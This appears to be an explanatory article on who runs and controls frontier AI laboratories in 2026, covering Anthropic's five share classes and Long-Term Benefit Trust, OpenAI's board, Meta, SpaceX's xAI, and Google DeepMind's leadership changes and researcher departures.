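# Leadership structure and talent retention at frontier AI laboratories

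## Who runs the frontier AI laboratories

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX each run a laboratory inside a much larger business. A few start-ups and several Chinese firms compete with them. Founders run some of these laboratories, and executives chosen by a parent company run others. All of them depend on senior researchers, meaning people who lead a major technical effort or whose work makes rivals compete to hire them.

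Researchers of that standing rarely have trouble finding another job, so a laboratory keeps them only as long as they prefer it to the alternatives. That preference may depend partly on who runs the laboratory.

### Why a few departures can matter

A large laboratory employs thousands of people, so it isn't obvious that losing four or five of them should make much difference.

Very few people have steered a large training run, which partly explains who runs the frontier laboratories. In a training run, engineers feed a model an enormous body of data while an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At the frontier, one run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so even a rich laboratory gets few attempts at full scale. Researchers first test their choices on small models (which data, what architecture, how large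 each adjustment should be), but what works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. Training may become unstable weeks into a run, or the model may stop improving. Someone then has to decide whether to go back to an earlier saved copy, change a setting or wait, while the chips cost money every hour. People learn to make these decisions by working on large runs, and there haven't been many.

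Much of what researchers learn is never written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no team got one working from written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had personal contact with somebody who had already built one. Applying this finding to AI is partly guesswork, but it seems reasonable because the leading laboratories keep much of their training method secret, which leaves a newcomer even less to read. A researcher who leaves takes some of this knowledge to the next employer. The laboratory keeps the code and internal documents, which limits the damage, but these don't always explain why a team made its choices.

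*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, summer 2026) lists trust, institutional knowledge and long collaboration among the things that research programmes need, and warns that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. These are a reporter's judgments and come without measurements, but people do sometimes leave in groups. Google lost four senior people at once in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left to co-found a research company called Discovery Loop and three other well-known Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). The parting was friendly. Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company and will supply it with computing power.

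Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the day, but this is weak evidence of how much losing Dean and his colleagues hurt the company, because Google announced a change at the top of DeepMind at the same time. Nolan also notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had already missed its June launch target, and that Google had lost two other prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Departures may delay models, but people may also leave a laboratory because its models are late. Google had the following generation, Gemini 4, on the market by late October. Nobody outside Google is in a good position to know whether this shows that a big laboratory can absorb such losses, or whether the people who left had already done much of the work on Gemini 4.

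Small laboratories are less able to absorb departures. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, in the summer of 2026, and Axios counted her as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Within days, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. Luke Metz rejoined OpenAI early in 2026 after a stint at Thinking Machines and was at Meta by late August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). One person can therefore account for two departures and two hires among these laboratories in the same year.

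### Running a laboratory and being able to remove its head

People who ask who controls a laboratory are usually asking two questions without realizing it. The first is who runs it day to day, which includes setting research priorities, allocating computing power, and hiring and firing. The second is who can remove that person.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A chief executive who loses the board's confidence can lose the job, but one who controls the shareholders' votes is much safer, because he or she can often replace the directors first. If the laboratory is a division of a larger company, the parent's chief executive can replace its head without involving the board or shareholders.

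A laboratory is *founder-led* if a founder runs it day to day, whether or not that founder controls the votes. *Founder control* is the founders' legal power to decide shareholder votes or fill board seats, whatever share of the company they own. A laboratory is *professionally managed* if its head is an executive whom a board or parent company appointed and can replace.

A founder can lead a company without controlling it, and OpenAI is the standard example. Sam Altman co-founded the company and was running it when its board fired him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He held no block of votes that could stop them. Four days later he was back, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The board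 had the legal power to dismiss Altman, so he did not have founder control, even though the dismissal did not last.

Meta has the opposite arrangement. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company, runs it and holds most of its votes, but he put an outsider, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI laboratory. Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) relays the two men's account of how a phone call between Zuckerberg and Wang, Meta's 29-year-old chief AI officer, grew into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and how the company's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". They told the story themselves on a podcast, so it may be tidier than the events were, but Wang clearly leads the laboratory because Zuckerberg chose him.

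### The heads of nine laboratories in December 2026

| Laboratory | Current head | Founder or appointee | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Founder | The board; an independent trust elects four of its seven directors |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Founder | The board, which overlaps heavily with that of OpenAI's non-profit foundation |
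| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Appointee | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet |
| Meta's AI division | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Appointee | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Meta |
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI arm | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Founder | SpaceX's board, in form; Musk has long held most of the shareholder votes |
| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the division | Appointee | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft |
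| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive | Founder | The board; the voting terms are not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, chief executive | Founder | The board, on which Murati reportedly held the deciding vote in 2025 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, chief executive | Founder | Probably only Liang, the controlling owner in early 2025 |

Some rows are more current than others. Filings and press reports from the second half of 2026 show the first five people in their posts. Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, and Sutskever took over Safe Superintelligence in mid-2025 after Meta hired away its previous chief executive. The ownership details for Thinking Machines and DeepSeek also date from 2025. Any of the last four rows may have changed since then, because such details changed often in 2026. For example, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave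 up the title of chief executive as recently as August and became the unit's chairman.

xAI changed its place and then its name. Musk folded it into SpaceX earlier in the year, and in October he said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's call to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Musk has a rocket company to run as well, which might make one doubt that he leads the laboratory day to day. He is at least close enough to irritate its engineers. In November he reportedly renamed their group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", a story that International Business Times UK carried in *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to rivals, Anthropic and Google among them.

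Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management under the filing, so they would have to work through the directors they choose. In early October, one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, as loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), so its appointees made up three of the six sitting directors. Two of the other three were Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board.

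A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic is therefore founder-led, and its founders control ordinary shareholder votes but not a majority of the board. Public investors have less say than the founders or the trust. They paid $81.3 billion for shares in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares open to them can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

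OpenAI's row raises a different question, whether the people who can remove the head ever would. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman selected the company's current board, and that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit meant to oversee the company, also sits on it. A critic quoted by Fortune conceded that the directors would probably do nothing "crazy" in the near term, but objected that the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable. For every laboratory, the last column records who holds the legal power to remove the head, not whether they would use it, and OpenAI's current directors are unlikely to behave like those of 2023.

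Founders head six of the nine laboratories. Appointees head the other three, which are all divisions of large, older companies. Five of the six founder-led laboratories are independent companies (xAI is the exception). Comparing founder-led laboratories with professionally managed ones therefore largely also means comparing independent companies with divisions of technology giants. These differ in age, size, what their shares might be worth in the future, and how many other businesses the boss must attend to. Nine cases are too few to separate these influences reliably with statistics, so a difference in retention between the two groups could have little to do with founders.

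### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation they think is failing. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it through argument, complaint or protest, which he called *voice*.

Staff who could easily leave have less reason to stay and argue, but their complaints carry more weight because management knows they could go. OpenAI's employees were in that position in November 2023. Unhappy researchers can also try to persuade the board if it has the power to dismiss the chief executive. If the chief executive controls the board, they have to persuade the chief executive, and if that fails they can put up with it or leave. More researchers might therefore leave under strong founder control, although a founder they admire could just as easily keep them for years.

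Some people leave for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the leadership. Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Dean told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company can make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Axios also cites money, computing power, influence over what a laboratory builds, and ambition as motives.

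Three questions remain. How do founder-led laboratories differ from professionally managed ones, once we distinguish running a laboratory from controlling it? Does a chief executive need technical depth, meaning the ability to judge frontier AI research first-hand? And how much does leadership affect whether senior researchers stay, when many other factors also influence that decision?

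## How founders hold control of a laboratory

Founders who sell shares to raise money usually give up votes, because an ordinary share carries one vote. Frontier models cost so much to train that founders who funded them this way would soon own only a small part of their company. Many technology founders keep control by reserving for themselves a second class of share with extra votes. A company can also let somebody other than its ordinary shareholders choose some of the directors. Anthropic does both, and outsiders can study its arrangements in some detail because it had to publish the terms before going public.

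Shares with extra votes used to be fairly rare. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Across all industries the figure was 41%, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg, who reports these numbers, also cites Ritter's finding that since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because founders can insist on extra votes when investors are desperate to buy, so the most promising companies are probably also the most likely to have them.

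### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The voting terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, match those in the October filing. The amendment proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but Anthropic (2026) announced the day after trading began that it had sold 1.127 billion at $83, for a total of $93.5 billion. The record $81.3 billion that news outlets reported at the debut excluded 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

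| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general votes | None |
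| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each by Lichtenberg's account, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. These shares carry only a small portion of the company's votes. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would reduce their combined stake to 2%.

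Before the prospectus came out, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that with one vote per share, Anthropic's founders would have little say after the company went public. Class F shares solve this problem by giving them extra votes. The founders led Anthropic without this form of control until 2026, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before.

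Class N stock, by contrast, gives a partner a stake but no vote. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of it alongside the public sale. They can still influence management in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, points out that the contracts attached to the prospectus allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A chief executive who needs that money has a reason to care what Google thinks, whoever holds the votes. Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Rijo also found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, which gives him somewhat more weight among ordinary shareholders than his own shares would.

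### Two votes, worked through

Class F has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares together have 49.9%. These matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

If the founders opposed an investor proposal for an annual report on safety incidents, it would fail by 499 votes to 501 even if every Class A share were voted for it. The 499 votes include those from the founders' own Class A shares, which they would presumably cast against the proposal. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

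Issuing more stock doesn't help the public either. If there are *A* Class A shares, the number of votes *F* on the founders' share has to satisfy

F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A.

The founders' single share gains about 1.004 billion votes for every billion new Class A shares that Anthropic issues. Founders elsewhere usually hold a fixed number of votes, so each new issue slightly reduces their percentage of the vote.

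The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so four of them can direct all 501 and outvote the other three founders and every public investor combined. Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela therefore need two more founders to agree with them before they can control the 50.1%.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention, an absence or a vacancy. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A shares split 60% to 40% in favour. Class A contributes 299.4 votes for and 199.6 against, and Class F contributes 300.6 for and 200.4 against. The proposal passes by 600 to 400, the same margin as if only Class A had voted. Founders who don't want public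 shareholders to decide the outcome therefore have a good reason to settle their disagreements before the vote.

### What happens when founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Four of the seven could leave, and the other three would still hold 50.1% of the votes. A fifth departure would start the 90-day period. If the majority rule works the same way in a smaller group, two of the remaining three founders could direct most of the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

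The founders' control of Anthropic depends on enough of them staying at the company. A rival would have to hire away five of them to end the others' control, so each founder has an interest in keeping the rest. At other companies, founders' extra votes usually belong to one person and don't depend on whether colleagues stay.

A provision for successors may weaken this connection. The seven founders can name confidential, ranked successors, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), so ordinary employees and shareholders can't know who is next in line. Lichtenberg describes the lapse rule as a count of the original founders. If that is right, successors could share control but not prolong it. If a successor can count as one of the three, founder control could continue long after the founders are gone.

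After a lapse, public investors would have all the general votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL, 2026), by two Reuters reporters, explains that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Directors at most large American companies face election every year. If each group contained one of the three seats open to shareholders, investors would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. The reporters note that companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers.

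#### Ben Mann's status

Anthropic has often described Ben Mann as a co-founder, but he has no part in the Class F vote. Mann helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the group that started Anthropic, and now co-leads Anthropic Labs, its experimental arm. The company acknowledged in a footnote to its prospectus that he has worked there since its founding in January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder". In the same footnote, it excluded him from the founders' company and from all references to co-founders elsewhere in the document.

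The seven voting founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina recounts several earlier times when Anthropic counted only these seven, including a public remark by Dario Amodei in 2024. Yet the company called Mann "cofounder" in an announcement on 14 October 2026, twelve days before it filed the prospectus. A spokesperson told the *San Francisco Standard*, which first reported the omission, that Mann's role hadn't changed and that it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder.

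No explanation for the exclusion is public, and it would be unwise to infer a falling-out. Mann's departure would not affect the Class F share, whereas Brown's or Olah's would bring it closer to lapsing. The prospectus does not count Mann as a co-founder, and Anthropic issues Class E shares to employees other than the co-founders, so he presumably qualifies for the employees' vote instead. Anthropic's founder retention rate also depends on whether one counts seven founders or eight.

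### What the trust can do

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But shareholders usually elect those directors and can replace any who favour the public too much. To address this, Anthropic in 2023 let the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a gradually increasing number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents this arrangement as the company's main innovation. The trustees now choose four of the seven directors.

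The four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei even if he, his sister and the remaining director all objected, assuming the board decides by simple majority. The founders couldn't then vote those four out, because their 50.1% fills only the other three seats. Popular AI rightly warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, since the two elect different directors.

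This calculation depends on a full board, which Anthropic didn't have for much of 2026. Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to loops, and his seat was still empty in October. His departure left the board with three of the trust's directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei could have won a vote on an ordinary question even if all the trust's directors opposed him. He couldn't have broken a tie in which he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own job, but a vote of three to three wouldn't have removed him anyway. By leaving the seat empty for months, the trustees gave up their majority on the board, which is their main power.

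The trust also receives advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice, loops infers, gives the trust time to object through its directors. The *Wall Street Journal*, in an article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also said the trust can stop company decisions, but called it opaque. That criticism has some merit, because when loops wrote, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a related voting agreement was public, and either could limit how the trustees use their power.

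#### Who can override it

Anthropic has always left a way to overrule the trustees. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and said it included them because the design was experimental. Fortune called this power a "kill switch" and treated it as the key difference from OpenAI's structure. Critics imagined an activist investor gathering enough shares, perhaps with help from large holders such as Amazon and Google, installing managers who cared only about profit, and selling once the price had risen.

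After the listing, insiders are best placed to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can do so by combining the founders' Class F votes with the staff's Class E votes, but that the founders can't do so alone. Class E shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters", so insiders could probably use the override to change or end the trust's powers, but not to veto its choices routinely. The difficulty of an override depends heavily on the size of the majority required among employees. Popular founders could expect the support of more than half their staff in most disputes, but reaching 85% would be much harder.

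This makes the trust safer from outside investors, who now have little prospect of gathering the votes to abolish it, but its survival depends on the founders and their staff, whom it is meant to restrain. Employees are arguably a better safeguard than shareholders because many of them joined for the company's mission and they see what happens inside, but they also own shares and work for the founders. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, so giving employees a vote could easily strengthen a chief executive whom the trust had decided to remove.

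#### Is the trust too weak?

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. A fifth seat was empty in late October. None of the four made his name in AI research, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. They may find it hard to tell when the company's researchers are wrong about a model.

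Anthropic can reply that trustees choose directors and don't need to judge models themselves. A trust with detailed authority over research would need a large staff and probably become a second management. The company also argues that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a claim that serves their interests but isn't absurd. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), investors should expect the company to ask them to be patient for years while it spends billions of dollars. Shareholders with full voting rights might lose patience and demand faster releases or less safety research. Under the present design, shareholders can sell their shares but can't force such a change.

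That defence covers pressure from investors much better than it covers mistakes by the founders. The only strong protection against the founders is the trust's right to elect four directors, and there is no publicly known case of the trust using it to defy them. The trustees may have agreed with the founders so far, or they may be reluctant to oppose them, and an outsider can't tell which.

Nasdaq's rules add little restraint on the founders' control. The exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's hold on the board, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Reuters found that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust doesn't have to elect the committee's choices, but Amodei takes part in a process that independent directors would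 otherwise run.

### Control at OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta

OpenAI's structure resembles Anthropic's, except that it has no founders' share. In October 2025 the company reached an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It owned only about a quarter of the company at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, so its power over the board comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake.

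Sam Altman has no equivalent of Class F. A majority of the company's directors could dismiss him, and he has only one vote among them. If they refused, the foundation could replace them with directors who would. In practice this second route is nearly useless, because the two boards overlap so much that the foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves. Altman is secure mainly because of what happened to the last board that dismissed him. Fortune's report that he selected the current directors overstates his role. Adam D'Angelo was already on the board that dismissed him, Bret Taylor joined under the settlement that brought him back, and a board without Altman chose Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman in March 2024.

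The structure may not be permanent either. A critic quoted by Fortune said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made it harder to go public at a good price. That is speculation, but listings do prompt such changes. Anthropic's founders acquired their extra votes as the company prepared to go public, and OpenAI's founders may want extra votes too.

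Elon Musk has a firmer hold on SpaceX, and through it on xAI. SpaceX has two classes of share, which give Musk significant voting power, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull. Before the merger with xAI, he held roughly 79% of the votes on about 42% of the equity, according to reports based on regulatory filings. The merger and the later stock-market listing will have changed those figures. Still, assuming Musk kept his votes, other shareholders' votes would have had to almost quadruple for him to lose his majority. According to press reports on the company's 2026 listing documents, only the holders of Class B shares, which carry extra votes, can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. He controls that class, so neither the board nor the other shareholders can remove him without his consent. No trust or foundation chooses the directors either, so researchers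 at xAI who want a different leader can appeal only to Musk.

Meta also has a class of shares with extra votes. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten. In 2025 there were about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares. The Class B shares therefore had 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or 61%, but made up only about 13% of the company's equity. Webull puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at about 60%. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he loses voting power when the company issues stock. If Meta sold another 150 million Class A shares, the Class B share of the votes would fall to about 59%.

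Meta's directors, unlike SpaceX's, could vote to dismiss their chief executive. Zuckerberg could then use his majority to elect a new board, which could reappoint him. He controls about 61% of the votes, compared with the 50.1% that Anthropic's founders can count on. He can also use his majority alone, whereas Amodei needs the agreement of three other founders and, even with it, can fill only three of seven board seats.

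None of this protects Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg can remove from the head of Meta's AI laboratory without a vote of any kind.

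## Laboratories run by appointed executives

A parent company that is unhappy with its laboratory can dismiss the head, but it also has many milder options. It decides whom the head reports to, how many chips the laboratory gets, when its models are due and which staff belong to it. Google has used all four of these powers at Google DeepMind, and reporters have covered this in more detail there than at Meta or Microsoft.

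### How a parent company governs a laboratory

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after selling it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million. Jeff Dean led Google Brain, a separate research unit in the United States. ChatGPT surprised Google, and in 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two units into Google DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). Hassabis became the merged laboratory's chief executive and Dean its chief scientist.

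Two years later, in June 2025, Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second job as Google's chief AI architect. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Kavukcuoglu moved to California and reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one. This gave Pichai a reporting line into the laboratory that bypassed its chief executive. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) drew on interviews with seven people who knew about the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Four of them said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence over the following months while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini.

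Computing power is the part of a frontier laboratory's budget that researchers care about most. Google designs its own AI chips but doesn't have enough of them, and any chip used to train Gemini is one that Google Cloud can't rent to outside customers such as Anthropic. One of Cai's sources said there had been tension between Cloud and DeepMind over the chips. An independent laboratory has to raise the money for its computing power, sometimes on hard terms, and its own product teams will want a share, but it doesn't have to compete for chips with another division that rents them to rivals.

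Deadlines also come partly from outside the laboratory. At its annual conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro "next month". It missed that date and another in mid-July, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Cai's sources said the model was delayed because it still trailed its rivals in internal tests, notably at coding. Two of them attributed the weakness to a shortage of computing power and to disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which had left coding with too few resources. If they are right, the parent's rationing of chips and managers inside the laboratory both contributed to the delay.

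Google has moved staff both into and out of DeepMind. In 2024 Pichai transferred the Gemini app team into the laboratory, as he announced in Google's *The AI opportunity*. In August 2026 DeepMind's leaders told employees that several non-technical teams were moving into Google's corporate structure. DeepMind has also changed people's jobs within the laboratory. The *Financial Times* reported in July that it had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists their new work as Gemini, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery. Most of that is still science, but the team that had won the laboratory its greatest scientific honour no longer existed in the same form.

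Alphabet can make a reasonable case for this degree of control because it pays for the chips and its products reach billions of people. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money and had worked against projects that might have earned revenue. His allies at Google rejected that description. Employees, however, told Nolan they feared losing the separation from Google that had given DeepMind its identity. A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

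Google DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, are both run by appointed executives, but Google's founders still have influence over them. Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title, addressed hundreds of employees in April and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Cai. One source said he had also used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems without human help. In 2025 Brin and his co-founder Larry Page together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so they could ultimately replace the board that oversees both executives.

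### The departures of June 2026

Noam Shazeer announced on 17 June that he was leaving Google for OpenAI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). He was one of Gemini's three technical leaders, with Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

Shazeer had left Google once before. In 2021 he helped build an early chatbot, LaMDA, and grew frustrated when the company was slow to turn it into a product. He co-founded a start-up, Character.AI, and returned in 2024, when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and rehire him with part of his team. He stayed for less than two years. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) found that current and former employees still described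 the company as bureaucratic and risk-averse, much as Shazeer reportedly had when he first left.

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Two colleagues from that project, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned the same month over Google's deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Earlier in the year, David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up.

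By late June neither Shazeer nor Jumper had said publicly why he was leaving. Kahn doubts that money was the reason, because both were already very well paid. He has interviewed Jumper many times and thinks Jumper wouldn't have gone unless the scientific opportunity at Anthropic looked better. This is an informed guess, though, and rich people do sometimes move for more money. Employees who spoke to Nolan gave a wider mix of reasons for the exits: rivals were bidding aggressively, Google was behind in the race, and some engineers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

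Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after the two announcements, and Kahn attributes the fall to the departures of Shazeer and Jumper. Markets worldwide were also falling sharply at around the same time, so some of the loss was probably unrelated.

### What changed on 5 August

Seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind. He also became chief scientist of Alphabet and kept his job running Isomorphic Labs, the group's drug-discovery company. He told staff that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area) felt close, and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Google published both messages in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis).

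Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Nobody inherited the title of chief executive, which some employees saw as a further loss of influence for DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years, though, and started its deep-learning team and led well-known research there.

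Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le left for Discovery Loop on the same day. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Pichai's message mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat. Vinyals and Le also mattered a good deal to Gemini. The project had lost all three of its technical leaders in seven weeks, first Shazeer and then Dean and Vinyals.

A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were not connected, while Alphabet gave Reuters no explanation for their timing. Dean told *Wired* that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire. That is consistent with coincidence, but also with senior people knowing a reorganisation was coming and thinking about their own plans. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

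Dean's stated reason for leaving, freedom from a public company's financial priorities, is about the kind of organisation he wants to work in. In June he had told graduates at the University of Washington that software lets "small groups of people" build things with enormous impact. A different head of DeepMind would not have changed Alphabet's size or its status as a public company. Personal loyalty also seems to have influenced at least Vinyals, whom Dean had brought to Google 13 years earlier. Vinyals wrote in his farewell note that Dean was now challenging him "to take the next leap".

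Shazeer, Jumper and Turner all left before Hassabis stepped aside, and Dean's group left on the day of the announcement, so the dates don't support the view that researchers left because a founder had stepped aside. The June departures could have been a response to a change that people saw coming, since Nolan reports months of rumours about power moving from London to California, but they could equally have helped to cause that change.

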